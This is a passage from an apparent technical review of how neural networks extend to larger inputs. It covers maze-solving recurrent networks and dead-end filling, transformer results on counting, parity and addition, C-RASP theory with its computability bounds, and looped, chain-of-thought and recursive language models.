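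Both networks handled large mazes well. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59×59 and then declined. The sizes PI-Net could solve also depended on a setting that controls how much memory the solver uses. With this set to 40, which seems to have been the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues had to raise it to 1,000 to get the better results.

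Knutson and colleagues also varied the start square, which in the training mazes was always a dead end with a single open neighbour. Allowing it several open neighbours would not make a maze look harder to a person, but it lowered accuracy on 9×9 mazes from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. More iterations did not help. The failure rate rose with the number of open neighbours but stayed about the same on larger mazes.

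The third axis was loops, which the researchers added by opening each remaining wall of a loop-free maze with probability p. Accuracy dropped rapidly as soon as p rose above zero, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers.

### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's wrong answers on these mazes included the loops. A simple method called dead-end filling makes the same mistake. It fills in every cell, other than the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbour, and repeats this until no such cells remain.

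In this small maze, S is the start, G is the goal and the lines are open passages:

```
S---A---B---G
    |   |
    C   D---E
```

C and E are dead ends, so the first round fills them. D now has only one open neighbour, B, so the second round fills it. The remaining cells, S, A, B and G, form the route. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, filling a dead end never removes part of the solution, and in a loop-free maze the process eventually removes everything else.

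Opening the wall between C and D creates a loop:

```
S---A---B---G
    |   |
    C---D---E
```

The first round fills E. C then has two open neighbours, A and D, and D has two, B and C. Neither is a dead end, so the process stops with C and D still marked as part of the answer. More rounds will not change this, because every cell on a loop always has at least two open neighbours.

The method suits a network of this kind because each cell only has to check its immediate neighbours, and the rule is the same in a maze of any size. A larger maze just needs more rounds to clear its longer side branches.

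Dead-end filling fails if the maze contains even one loop. A loop-free 9×9 maze has 16 walls between cells that could be opened. If each is opened independently with probability p, the maze stays loop-free with probability (1 − p)^16. A pure dead-end filler would therefore solve about 85% of these mazes at p = 0.01 and 19% at p = 0.1. A 99×99 maze has 2,401 such walls, so it would almost certainly contain a loop even at p = 0.01.

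Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two gave identical outputs 98.8% of the time, including on mazes where both were wrong. PI-Net matched dead-end filling exactly much less often, because its outputs often looked similar but lacked some segments.

The start-square results don't fit this account. Dead-end filling solves every loop-free maze, however many neighbours the start has, but DT-Net failed on 28% of the 9×9 mazes in that test. Many of its mistakes were on the start square or right beside it. Perhaps the network never learned to clear a side branch attached to the start, since no training maze had one. But that would not explain why some of its failed answers were missing large parts of the route.

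Earlier research had already suggested that DT-Net worked roughly like dead-end filling. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that it would extend to large mazes and fail on loops. They would also have wrongly predicted that it would succeed on the new start squares. Knowing a network's approximate algorithm gives good forecasts for changes that affect the algorithm itself, but it can miss quirks in how the network carries it out.

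### Training on loops

The obvious remedy is to include loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different values of p. They reused DT-Net's design but replaced PI-Net with a simpler relative called IT-Net, because they found PI-Net's training code hard to adapt. They then tested the networks on mazes of many sizes and loop densities.

Overall accuracy rose sharply when p in training increased from 0 to 0.01, especially for DT-Net. About 15% of 9×9 mazes contain a loop at p = 0.01, so the training data changed more than the small increase in p suggests. Even so, the result fits Chen and colleagues' point that a few examples can rule out a mistaken rule.

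However, the networks trained on mazes with loops did not extend as far in size. They got worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes, whereas DT-Net trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The outputs of the networks trained with loops also no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

Loops probably make mazes harder to solve with a simple local rule. In a loop-free maze, the network can rule out a cell as soon as it has only one open neighbour. When there are two ways round a loop, the network has to compare their lengths, and the difference may depend on cells far away. On a 9×9 maze, the network may be able to use rules of thumb that stop working on larger ones.

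The training data did not entirely determine what the networks learned. Of the networks trained on the same kind of loop-free mazes, IT-Net did best on mazes with loops. Its design and training method led it to learn a different rule from the others.

Newer networks generalize even further beyond their training size on loop-free mazes. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with about 10,000 weights (DT-Net has 784,000) on the same 9×9 mazes. It solved every test maze at 59×59 and at 201×201. Its activity spreads along the corridors and then retreats from the dead ends, so it might well fail on loops too, but it was tested at larger sizes only on loop-free mazes. For mazes with several routes, Etcheverry and colleagues trained a separate network and tested it only at its training size, 30×30. It reproduced the target route in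 87% or 95% of cases, depending on which standard algorithm had produced the targets. Neither study reports a network that learns to handle loops on small mazes and then does so reliably on much larger ones.

### Settling on an answer

Bansal and colleagues thought that converging to a fixed point kept their networks from overthinking. Knutson and colleagues checked this by tracking the networks' internal states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400 on loop-free mazes. PI-Net always reached a fixed point, but DT-Net rarely did. On 98 of 100 59×59 mazes, DT-Net's state kept alternating between two points, and on the other two it alternated between two closed loops of states.

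DT-Net solved these mazes anyway, because its final layers produce the same answer from all of those states. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every 69×69 maze in the test but got some of them wrong. Convergence to a fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving large mazes. A program that reads DT-Net's answer only once the internal state stops changing would usually never return one.

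Convergence can still help a forecaster judge whether extra iterations are safe, but predicting whether the answer will be right takes other evidence. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* that once a network's state has too little movement left to cross the boundary between one answer and another, further iterations cannot change the answer. They also trained a Sudoku network with a term that rewards settling, and removing that term cut its accuracy on harder puzzles from 34% to 3%. But another version, without the component that passes information along rows, columns and boxes, settled more strongly than any other and solved no puzzles. DT-Net's answers on mazes with loops are also stable but wrong.

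### A wrong goal or a limited method

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which DT-Net learned to remove dead ends instead of finding the shortest route. The two goals give identical answers on every training maze and different answers only when there are loops, much as the goals of reaching a door and reaching something red differ in the example from Hubinger and colleagues. In mazes with loops, DT-Net still removes the dead ends correctly and leaves everything else, which looks more like competent pursuit of a different goal than like erratic behaviour.

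But the same could be said of almost any program with a consistent fault. A calculator that ignores everything after the third digit is competent at adding the first three digits, but it would be odd to conclude that this is its goal. Before crediting DT-Net with the goal of removing dead ends, we would want some sign that it can reach that result in more than one way, or that it compares possible answers by how well they achieve it. Dead-end filling is a fixed procedure that does neither, and it happens to produce the shortest route when there are no loops. A solver whose goal was to find the shortest route, but which had only this procedure, would make exactly the same mistakes.

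The start-square results are more direct evidence against the goal explanation. Those mazes have no loops, so removing the dead ends gives the same answer as finding the route. DT-Net still fails on 28% of the 9×9 ones, which a difference in goals cannot explain.

Retraining provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If DT-Net had a general ability to solve mazes but pursued the wrong target, training on a few loops might have corrected the target without reducing its ability to solve larger mazes. But the networks that learned to handle loops were less able to scale to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, so this does not rule out that further training of the original DT-Net would have preserved both abilities. Still, the present evidence favors describing the failure on loops as a failure of skill, meaning that the network learned a method that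 works only on mazes without loops.

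## Transformers on counting and addition, and the theory that predicts which tasks extend

The Sokoban and maze networks can repeat the same computation more times when a problem gets larger. A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed stack of layers and runs through it once for each symbol it writes. (Looped transformers, which repeat their layers, are an exception.)

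A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, digits or other symbols. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position gather information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The same weights apply at every position, so a transformer can run on longer inputs than it trained on, but whether it gets them right depends heavily on the task.

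### Counting extends, parity does not

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on seven simple tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. In the parity task, it receives a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones is odd or even.

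| Task | Longest training problems | Result on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 60 | nearly perfect at 150, the longest length tested |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | 10 | median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying a string with no repeated symbols | 40 | perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | 35 | strong at 50 |
| Copying a string made of two symbols | various | failed at 50 |
| Ordinary addition | various | no better than chance 5 tokens past training |
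| Parity | various | no better than chance 5 tokens past training |

The counting result is slightly less impressive than it looks. The endpoints also ranged from 0 to 155 in training, so every number the model needed had already appeared there, and only the length of the sequence was new. Still, the gap between counting and parity is huge, even though parity doesn't look any harder to a person.

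A short procedure solves the counting task at any length. The model finds the most recent start marker and reads the two endpoints that follow it. If it has written nothing yet, it writes the first endpoint. If the last number it wrote is the second endpoint, it stops. Otherwise, it writes the next number up. Each step takes the same small amount of work however long the sequence is. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that the trained models follow this procedure. The training data had to contain a mixture of lengths, because models trained on sequences of a single length did not extend at all.

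Copying a string with no repeated symbols is similar. The model finds the symbol it has just written in the original string and writes the one that follows it there. If the string contains only a's and b's, the symbol it has just written might appear twenty times, so the model has to keep track of its exact place.

The natural way to compute parity is to read the bits in order and flip the answer at every 1. This takes one sequential step per bit, and a transformer's fixed number of layers can't provide enough steps for long strings. The model could instead count all the 1s in parallel and check whether the total is even, but longer strings can have totals that never appeared in training.

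Ordinary addition poses two problems. The model writes the leftmost digit first, but carries come from the right. It also has to find the matching digits of the two numbers, and the distance between matching digits depends on the length of the numbers.

### The RASP-L conjecture

To turn these explanations into a general rule, Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a restricted version of an earlier programming language called RASP. RASP's operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. A program can transform every position at once or let each position gather information from earlier ones, but it can't contain a loop, because the number of layers is fixed. RASP-L is meant to include only what transformers learn easily. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the midpoint of the input.

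The conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes that solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

This rests on a guess that transformers have an inductive bias toward learning the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

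Zhou and colleagues tested this guess against the rival idea that transformers learn the formula of lowest degree. Their model received 20 bits and had to decide whether all of them were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree formula ignores those five bits, since they never affect the answer in training. But a RASP-L program can search the whole input for a zero in one line, and leaving out the last five bits would make it longer. The transformer checked all 20 bits, and it was right on every test where the zero was among the last five.

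The researchers also used the conjecture to find fixes for the tasks that failed. For addition, they reversed the digits so that carries move in the direction the model writes. They also added index hints, which are letters that mark each digit's place. With hints but no reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the model can match digits by their letters. For parity, they added hints and had the model write down the running answer at every 1. All the parity models trained on strings of up to 40 bits were then perfect at 50 bits, and most addition models were perfect on 50-digit sums when their longest training sums had more than 40 digits.

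Writing out intermediate steps does not always help. For the most-frequent-symbol task, the researchers designed steps that look natural to a person but need a longer RASP-L program, and accuracy fell.

The addition experiments also tested extrapolation to longer sums and to longer carry chains, which are easy to confuse. With index hints but the digits in their usual order, models handled longer sums of random digits but failed on longer sums in which a carry runs through every column, such as 381 + 619. Random sums rarely test this, because a column passes on a carry from its right only when its own two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. Models trained on sums with carry chains of every length also handled longer sums with a carry through every column.

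The conjecture has been useful, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict how far a model will extend on a given task or how varied the training data must be.

### Longer sums and lucky training runs

A separate team, mostly at Google DeepMind, soon extended addition much further. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models on sums of up to 40 digits, using reversed digits, index hints and a better way of representing distances between tokens. The best of ten runs was more than 98% accurate on 100-digit sums, 2.5 times the training length. Earlier transformers had reached at most 1.5 times their training length.

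That range is modest compared with the million-digit sums of Wei's network. It couldn't have gone much higher, because the hints came from a list of 102 symbols, which limits the format to just over 100 digits.

The differences between training runs matter more for forecasting. The ten runs differed only in their random starting weights. All were perfect on new sums of the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training examples had a similar effect. Bear and colleagues' recurrent networks varied as much between runs, so the problem isn't limited to transformers. Larger models did not extend more reliably. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million.

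The range grew faster than the training length:

| Longest training sums | Longest sums the model handled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

Someone with only the first three rows would probably have guessed a ratio of 1.75 for the fourth, or 70 digits. That guess would have been too low and would not have reflected the variation between runs.

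Training on one task can also help a model handle longer inputs on another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on reversed addition of up to 16 digits did not extend to longer numbers. They then trained models on addition together with two related tasks at up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries fall. In the best runs, addition extended about as far as the related tasks did, although results again varied between runs. An unrelated task, copying the first number, gave no benefit, so practice on longer inputs was not enough by itself.

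The same thing happened with some string and maze tasks. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM, a small language model, from different points in its original training on text and code, and trained each one further on reversed addition. The model could not do the task beforehand, but after this training the later versions could handle longer sums than the earlier ones. The training examples for a task are therefore a poor guide to a language model's range on that task, since some of the range may come from the rest of its training.

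### C-RASP, a language that allows proofs

RASP-L was never fully formal, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a stricter language called C-RASP, where the C stands for counting.

Each line of a C-RASP program produces either a yes-or-no answer or a whole number at every position of a string. A line can check the symbol at that position or combine answers from earlier lines. It can also count how many positions so far satisfy an earlier line, and add, subtract or compare such counts. The version Huang and colleagues used also lets programs refer to nearby positions and to regular patterns such as every second position. The program's answer for the whole string is the value of the last line at the last position.

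One of their examples is a five-line program that decides whether a string contains an a directly followed by a b. On the string "baaba" it works like this:

| Line | b | a | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of a's at the position just before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Is this a b, and is line 2 yes? | no | no | no | yes | no |
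| 4. Number of yeses in line 3 so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The last entry is yes, so the program accepts the string. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string, so it works equally well on a million symbols.

A C-RASP program can count the ones in a string, but C-RASP has no operation that tests whether a count is even. Comparing the count with 0, 2, 4 and so on works only up to the largest number in the program's finite list. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length.

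They then proved that transformers trained by an idealized learner extend to longer inputs on every task that a C-RASP program can solve. For each length n, the learner receives the correct answers for all inputs up to length n/2 and picks a transformer that fits them with a nearly minimal penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers, the size of the weights, the numerical precision and how much attention depends on the distance between far-apart positions. For any such task, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n.

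The proof works by elimination. The penalty limits the learner to a finite number of distinct algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are longer than all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

The researchers proved that ordinary addition and copying arbitrary strings have no solution of the kind the theorem covers. Suppose Alice has the first half of a string, Bob has the second half, and Bob wants to reproduce what the transformer computes on his half. A transformer of this kind mostly uses totals from the first half, so the message Alice needs to send grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. A total of up to 1,000, for example, takes about ten bits. But to check whether his half is an exact copy of 1,000 random bits, Bob needs all 1,000. On long enough strings, Alice's message is too short to contain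 the information that copying requires.

Huang and colleagues checked the theory by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and testing them on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the models succeeded and failed where the theory predicted. They also tried 17 sets of strings from an earlier study, where the model had to predict which symbols could come next. It extended to longer strings on the 13 sets that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that don't. One of those four looks trivial, because the model only has to remember whether the last symbol other than e was an a or a b.

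However, the researchers adjusted the training settings until a model did well on lengths up to 100. The positive results therefore mean only that a transformer can extend on these tasks with suitable settings, not that any given run will.

Chain of thought doesn't remove these limits by itself. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that even when a model writes out its steps, the guarantee covers only problems that a circuit of fixed depth could solve if the set of symbols is fixed. The obstacles are copying, and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues overcame both by giving each location its own label and having the model record every change of value. The number of labels has to grow with the problem, much as the addition models needed a new hint for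 every digit.

### Why no formula gives the required training length

The theorem from Huang and colleagues guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, but it does not specify a sufficient length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* examines whether a computer could calculate such a length from the size of the program to be learned.

For some kinds of program, short training strings are enough to identify the rule. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of n states it is in. A learner that picks the smallest automaton consistent with its data can identify the right one from strings of length at most 2n − 2. Parity takes two states, so this learner would learn it from strings of at most two bits. Since so little data is needed to identify the rule, parity is hard for transformers because of their inductive bias.

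The same paper shows that a computable bound exists exactly when a computer can always decide whether two programs give the same answers on all strings. If there is a computable bound, the computer can run both programs on every string up to that length and compare their answers. Conversely, if it can decide equivalence, it can find all the pairs of programs up to a given size that are not equivalent. It can then search for the shortest string on which each pair differs and use the length of the longest of these strings as the bound.

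The paper found bounds for C-RASP programs with one layer of counting and for some with two. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gave bounds for certain one- and two-layer transformers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then proved that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, or even for depth-two programs as a whole, which can count positions that themselves depend on a count.

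Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists. Yang and colleagues showed how to turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it doesn't. A procedure that decides whether any two C-RASP programs are equivalent could compare this program with one that always rejects. That would solve Hilbert's problem, so no procedure can decide equivalence for all C-RASP programs.

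The translation first breaks the equation into small pieces of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, where c is a fixed number. A string represents the value of each variable by how often a letter appears. For addition, the program checks that there are as many z's as x's and y's combined. Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP can't multiply counts. This string represents 2 × 3 = 6:

```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
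```

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's (the spaces are only for readability). The program has to check that every block of z's is as long as the row of x's, but it can only compare how many of each letter have appeared so far. The capital letters solve this. At every y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. If the letters also come in the right order, every block must have the right length.

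Finally, the program joins the pieces with separators and checks that each variable has the same value in all of them.

The equation x² = 61y² + 1, where y must be at least 1, shows how badly this can go for a learner. Its smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049. A fairly short program can encode the equation, but the first string it accepts would contain more than three quintillion symbols, because the string represents x² with that many z's. On every shorter string, the program gives the same answers as one that always rejects. This is Kripke's problem about "plus" and "quaddition" again, except that the two rules first differ at a far larger input. Other polynomial equations can be much worse, since no computable function of an equation's size limits how large its smallest solution can be.

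### Exponential bounds for transformers that round

Yang and colleagues' impossibility result applies to transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input gets longer. Real computers round every number to a fixed number of bits. A transformer that also rounds inside its attention can count only up to a fixed threshold, and Yang and colleagues proved that a computable bound does exist for such models. The bound grows exponentially with model size.

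In the worst case, this can't be improved. A one-layer transformer with about p bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2^p a's, but the answer is no for every string shorter than 2^p symbols. With p = 20, the answer can be yes only for strings of more than a million symbols.

If a learner needs every string up to an exponential length, the number of training strings is doubly exponential. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced this to a single exponential by using compressed strings, in which "a million a's followed by a b" takes only a few characters to write. They proved that if two programs of the relevant kinds differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description. The learner can therefore skip every string that lacks one.

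This result also helps explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. If a parity task allows at most 50 a's, a C-RASP program can solve it by checking whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will extend on this task, but in experiments they don't. Zetzsche and colleagues point to the size of the program. The list of counts to check grows in proportion to the limit, so the bound on the number of training examples grows exponentially with the limit. Checking whether there are more than 50 a's takes only one comparison, and that program grows only with the number of digits in the limit. Its bound grows much more slowly, and transformers do extend on that task.

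This refinement is sensible, and it restores the original conjecture's requirement that the program be short. The explanation is still incomplete, because the exponential figure for limited parity is an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and the true number could be smaller.

### A few long examples

A limited budget of training tokens can cover many short examples or a few long ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) worked out the trade-off between the number of examples and their length for transformers that round, in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*.

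One of their tasks is to detect whether a string contains every symbol of an alphabet. With 15 symbols, no string shorter than 15 can contain them all, and a random string of exactly 15 does so only about once in 335,000 tries. A model could therefore see a hundred thousand examples and reasonably learn to answer no every time. At length 50, about 60% of random strings contain every symbol, so a few examples make the rule clear.

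Henry and colleagues proved that something similar holds in general. If the training examples are shorter than a threshold length C, no number of them guarantees that the model will extend. At length C, the guarantee may require on the order of s^C examples, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Lengthening the examples from C to sC cuts this number by a factor of at least s^C / 2. With two symbols and C = 20, for example, doubling the length cuts it by a factor of at least 500,000. Beyond sC, lengthening the examples brings little benefit, and adding more examples helps more.

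They then trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of examples needed. More complex tasks needed both longer training strings and more of them, while the size of the trained model made relatively little difference. These results fit the theory, although they include only runs in which the model was perfect on its training data.

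The advice to include some examples long enough to show the behaviour that matters seems sound, but the theory does not yet give usable numbers. Its bounds contain constants that depend on how many different values the computer's number format can represent, and these constants are enormous at ordinary precision. Henry and colleagues say their results predict rates of growth, not realistic figures for a particular model.

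### From guarantees to forecasts

The uncomputability theorem rules out a formula that covers every C-RASP program of a given size and guarantees correct answers at all lengths. It does not rule out the much more modest predictions that forecasters usually want, such as whether one particular network will get 95% of 200-digit sums right.

No algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), but programmers often prove that a particular program does. Similarly, someone who had established that a network runs the five-line program for "ab" could be confident about its behavior at untested lengths, at least until rounding errors became important.

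The positive theorems also don't guarantee that an individual network will extend to longer inputs. They assume a learner that fits the data perfectly and, in Huang and colleagues' case, also minimizes an explicit penalty. Ordinary training adjusts the weights gradually and may arrive at a different rule. Huang and colleagues' main theorem guarantees success on tasks with a C-RASP program, but it doesn't rule out that a model might extend somewhat on tasks without one, so the lack of a program doesn't prove that a network will fail at a specific longer length.

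C-RASP is therefore most useful for predicting which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs than they were trained on. Before anyone trains a model, it gives good reason to expect that transformers can do this for counting and will struggle with parity. It does not predict how far a particular network will extend. In the DeepMind addition experiments, even testing a network partway through training would not have shown this, because accuracy on long sums kept changing between training steps after accuracy on sums of the trained lengths had levelled off.

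## Language models that repeat the same computation

Developers have three main ways to let a transformer do more work on longer problems despite its fixed number of layers. They can run the same layers repeatedly, have the model write out intermediate steps, or let it call itself on parts of the problem.

Suppose five people each hold a ball of a different colour. The model reads a list of swaps, such as "Ann and Bob swap, then Bob and Eve swap", and must report who holds which ball at the end.

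A looped transformer repeatedly applies one block of layers to its own output, as the maze networks do. Each pass could carry out the next swap, so a longer list would need more passes but no new kind of step. With a chain of thought, the model writes down who holds what after each swap, and each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. A recursive language model opens a fresh context (the text it can read at one time) that contains only the starting positions and the first few swaps. It solves that part, returns the result and opens another context for the next few swaps, so each context contains only a short list.

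In each case, a 40-swap problem could consist entirely of steps the model practised on 10-swap problems. But a looped model has to rewrite its internal state more times, and a model using a chain of thought has to find its place in a longer text. A recursive model avoids most of this extra work if it divides the problem correctly.

Following swaps is likely to be hard for an ordinary transformer, because a model that could do it at every length could also compute parity, which has no C-RASP program. For example, if every swap is either Ann with Bob or Cat with Dan, Ann ends up with her own ball exactly when the number of Ann–Bob swaps is even.

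### Following swaps in a loop

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained small transformers on lists of 2 to 10 swaps, giving them the correct final arrangement but none of the intermediate ones. The simplest looped model had one layer, which ran once per swap and received the whole input again on every pass, as in the maze networks with recall. They compared it with an ordinary seven-layer transformer that did about the same amount of computation on the training problems. Both models were perfect on new lists of the trained lengths.

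The table shows how often the models got all five balls right on longer lists, averaged over three training runs. The four-layer and twelve-layer models were also twice as wide as the others.

| Swaps | One layer, looped | Seven layers, not looped | Four layers, looped | Twelve layers, not looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% | 99.4% | 38.1% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 0% | 35.1% | 0% |

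Looping gave no advantage on lists of 40 to 80 swaps. Every model scored close to zero and predicted the colour of any single ball about as well as a random guess among five colours.

The looped models' error rate per swap must rise steeply as the list gets longer, because the simplest forecast, which assumes a constant, independent chance of error at each swap, would have been badly wrong. Under that assumption, the one-layer model's score of 90.6% at around 15 swaps would imply about 82% at 30. The same calculation gives about 99% for the four-layer model.

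Having too few passes explains only a little of this. In one run of a two-layer looped model, accuracy on 20–40 swaps was 20.0% with one pass per swap, 29.4% with a quarter more passes, and 24.4% with three times as many passes. The drop with the most passes is a mild case of the overthinking seen in maze networks.

The good results also depend on an unusually convenient input format that uses a single symbol for each swap. When Jung and colleagues labelled the symbols with their absolute positions in the list, the one-layer looped model's accuracy on 11–19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When they also spelled out each swap as a short sentence, accuracy fell to 0.3%. A loop can repeat a step only if the next swap looks much the same wherever it appears, which is rarely the case in ordinary text.

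### Why the loop breaks down

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) traced a similar failure inside a looped transformer. The model had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another in a network of facts. They trained it on chains of up to 11 relations. Its accuracy was 100% on chains of 11, about 70% on chains of 19 and under 2% on chains of 29.

The model keeps the current entity at one fixed position and shifts its attention to the next relation on each pass. The researchers built pairs of chains, one with 19 relations and one with the same 19 followed by ten more. Before a given step, they copied the internal state at that position from the shorter run into the longer one. Across steps 12 to 19, this raised accuracy in the longer run from 5.5% to 83.6%.

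Those steps required the same operations in both runs, but the ten extra relations had corrupted the stored state before the model reached those steps. Errors on a short problem can therefore underestimate errors on the same steps of a longer one. The model also rarely recovered from a mistake. In 21 of 64 separate chains of 19 relations, it went wrong partway through and never permanently recovered.

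A different kind of loop may work on much longer inputs. Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, built networks that read one symbol at a time, update an internal state several times and carry it forward to the next symbol. One network, trained to match nested brackets in sequences of up to 40 symbols, kept about 80% accuracy per symbol on sequences of 100,000. Looped transformers that did not carry a state forward failed to generalize to longer sequences on the study's tasks. The 80% result is much better than a collapse at four times the training length, but it is still far too low for a task that any single error ruins.

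### Chains of thought and recursive calls

A chain of thought stores intermediate results as written symbols, so they can't degrade as an internal state can. But the model has to work with an ever longer text, which contains more irrelevant material that it might rely on.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. (They are not the team that proved the C-RASP bounds.) Their models evaluated nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

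Two six-layer transformers were trained on the same worked solutions, the longest of which had 595 tokens. The flat model could read the whole solution so far. The recursive model could read only the call it was working on, such as square(4), and returned only the answer.

| Length relative to the training limit | Flat chain of thought | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
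| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

In a separate test, the researchers trained on calls nested up to ten deep and tested on deeper ones. The flat model lost accuracy steadily, while the recursive model's accuracy stayed high.

Tests within the training range would not have revealed the difference. Yang and colleagues proved that a flat model can imitate a recursive one with only slightly more machinery, so both can represent the right rule. But the full text may also contain a simpler rule that fits the training problems. To show this, they built training problems in which a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. On new problems where the two differed, the flat model gave the inner value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The recursive model was right 87.3% of the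 time.

The flat models followed the planted shortcut in 70% to 99% of cases across six such experiments. These results show that the models can learn such shortcuts, but not that shortcuts caused the failures on longer solutions. The recursive model's training data also helped it a lot by already dividing every problem into calls. Its accuracy fell on the longest solutions, where some individual calls were longer than any in training.

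For some tasks, language models do worse when they write out the steps than when they answer immediately. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) created 23 million true or false statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and paired each with a formal proof that it is true or that it is false. They fine-tuned open language models either to write the proof before answering or to answer directly. Within each family of statements, they trained the models on those with proofs up to the median length and tested them on those that need longer proofs.

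Writing proofs usually helped on broad families, which contain many different statements of a given size, when the proofs were fairly short. Direct answers did better on two narrow families. Their lead reached 50 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model on versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of such statements can grow exponentially, and many of the proof-writing models' failures were proofs they never finished.

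In the other narrow family, deciding whether a statement is true only requires checking whether one proposition appears in a list. A transformer can probably do that with a single lookup, even though a written proof takes many steps. Tong and colleagues trained their models to copy fixed proofs, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models that learn which steps to write through reinforcement learning. The result still makes the number of steps in a written solution a doubtful measure of how hard a problem is for a model that answers directly.

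External memory is another way to keep the steps short. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained models with a fixed amount of internal memory to add numbers by moving pointers through an external store. A model trained on numbers of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers.

### The sharing factor

All these methods depend on the model learning one step that it can reuse at every length. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found a way to measure this without any long test problems. They compare the amount of data needed to learn each length separately with the amount needed to learn all the lengths together:

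sharing factor = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N₂ is the smallest number of training examples that lets a model learn problems of length 2 alone, and so on up to the longest training length, L. N_joint is the smallest number that lets a single model learn all those lengths.

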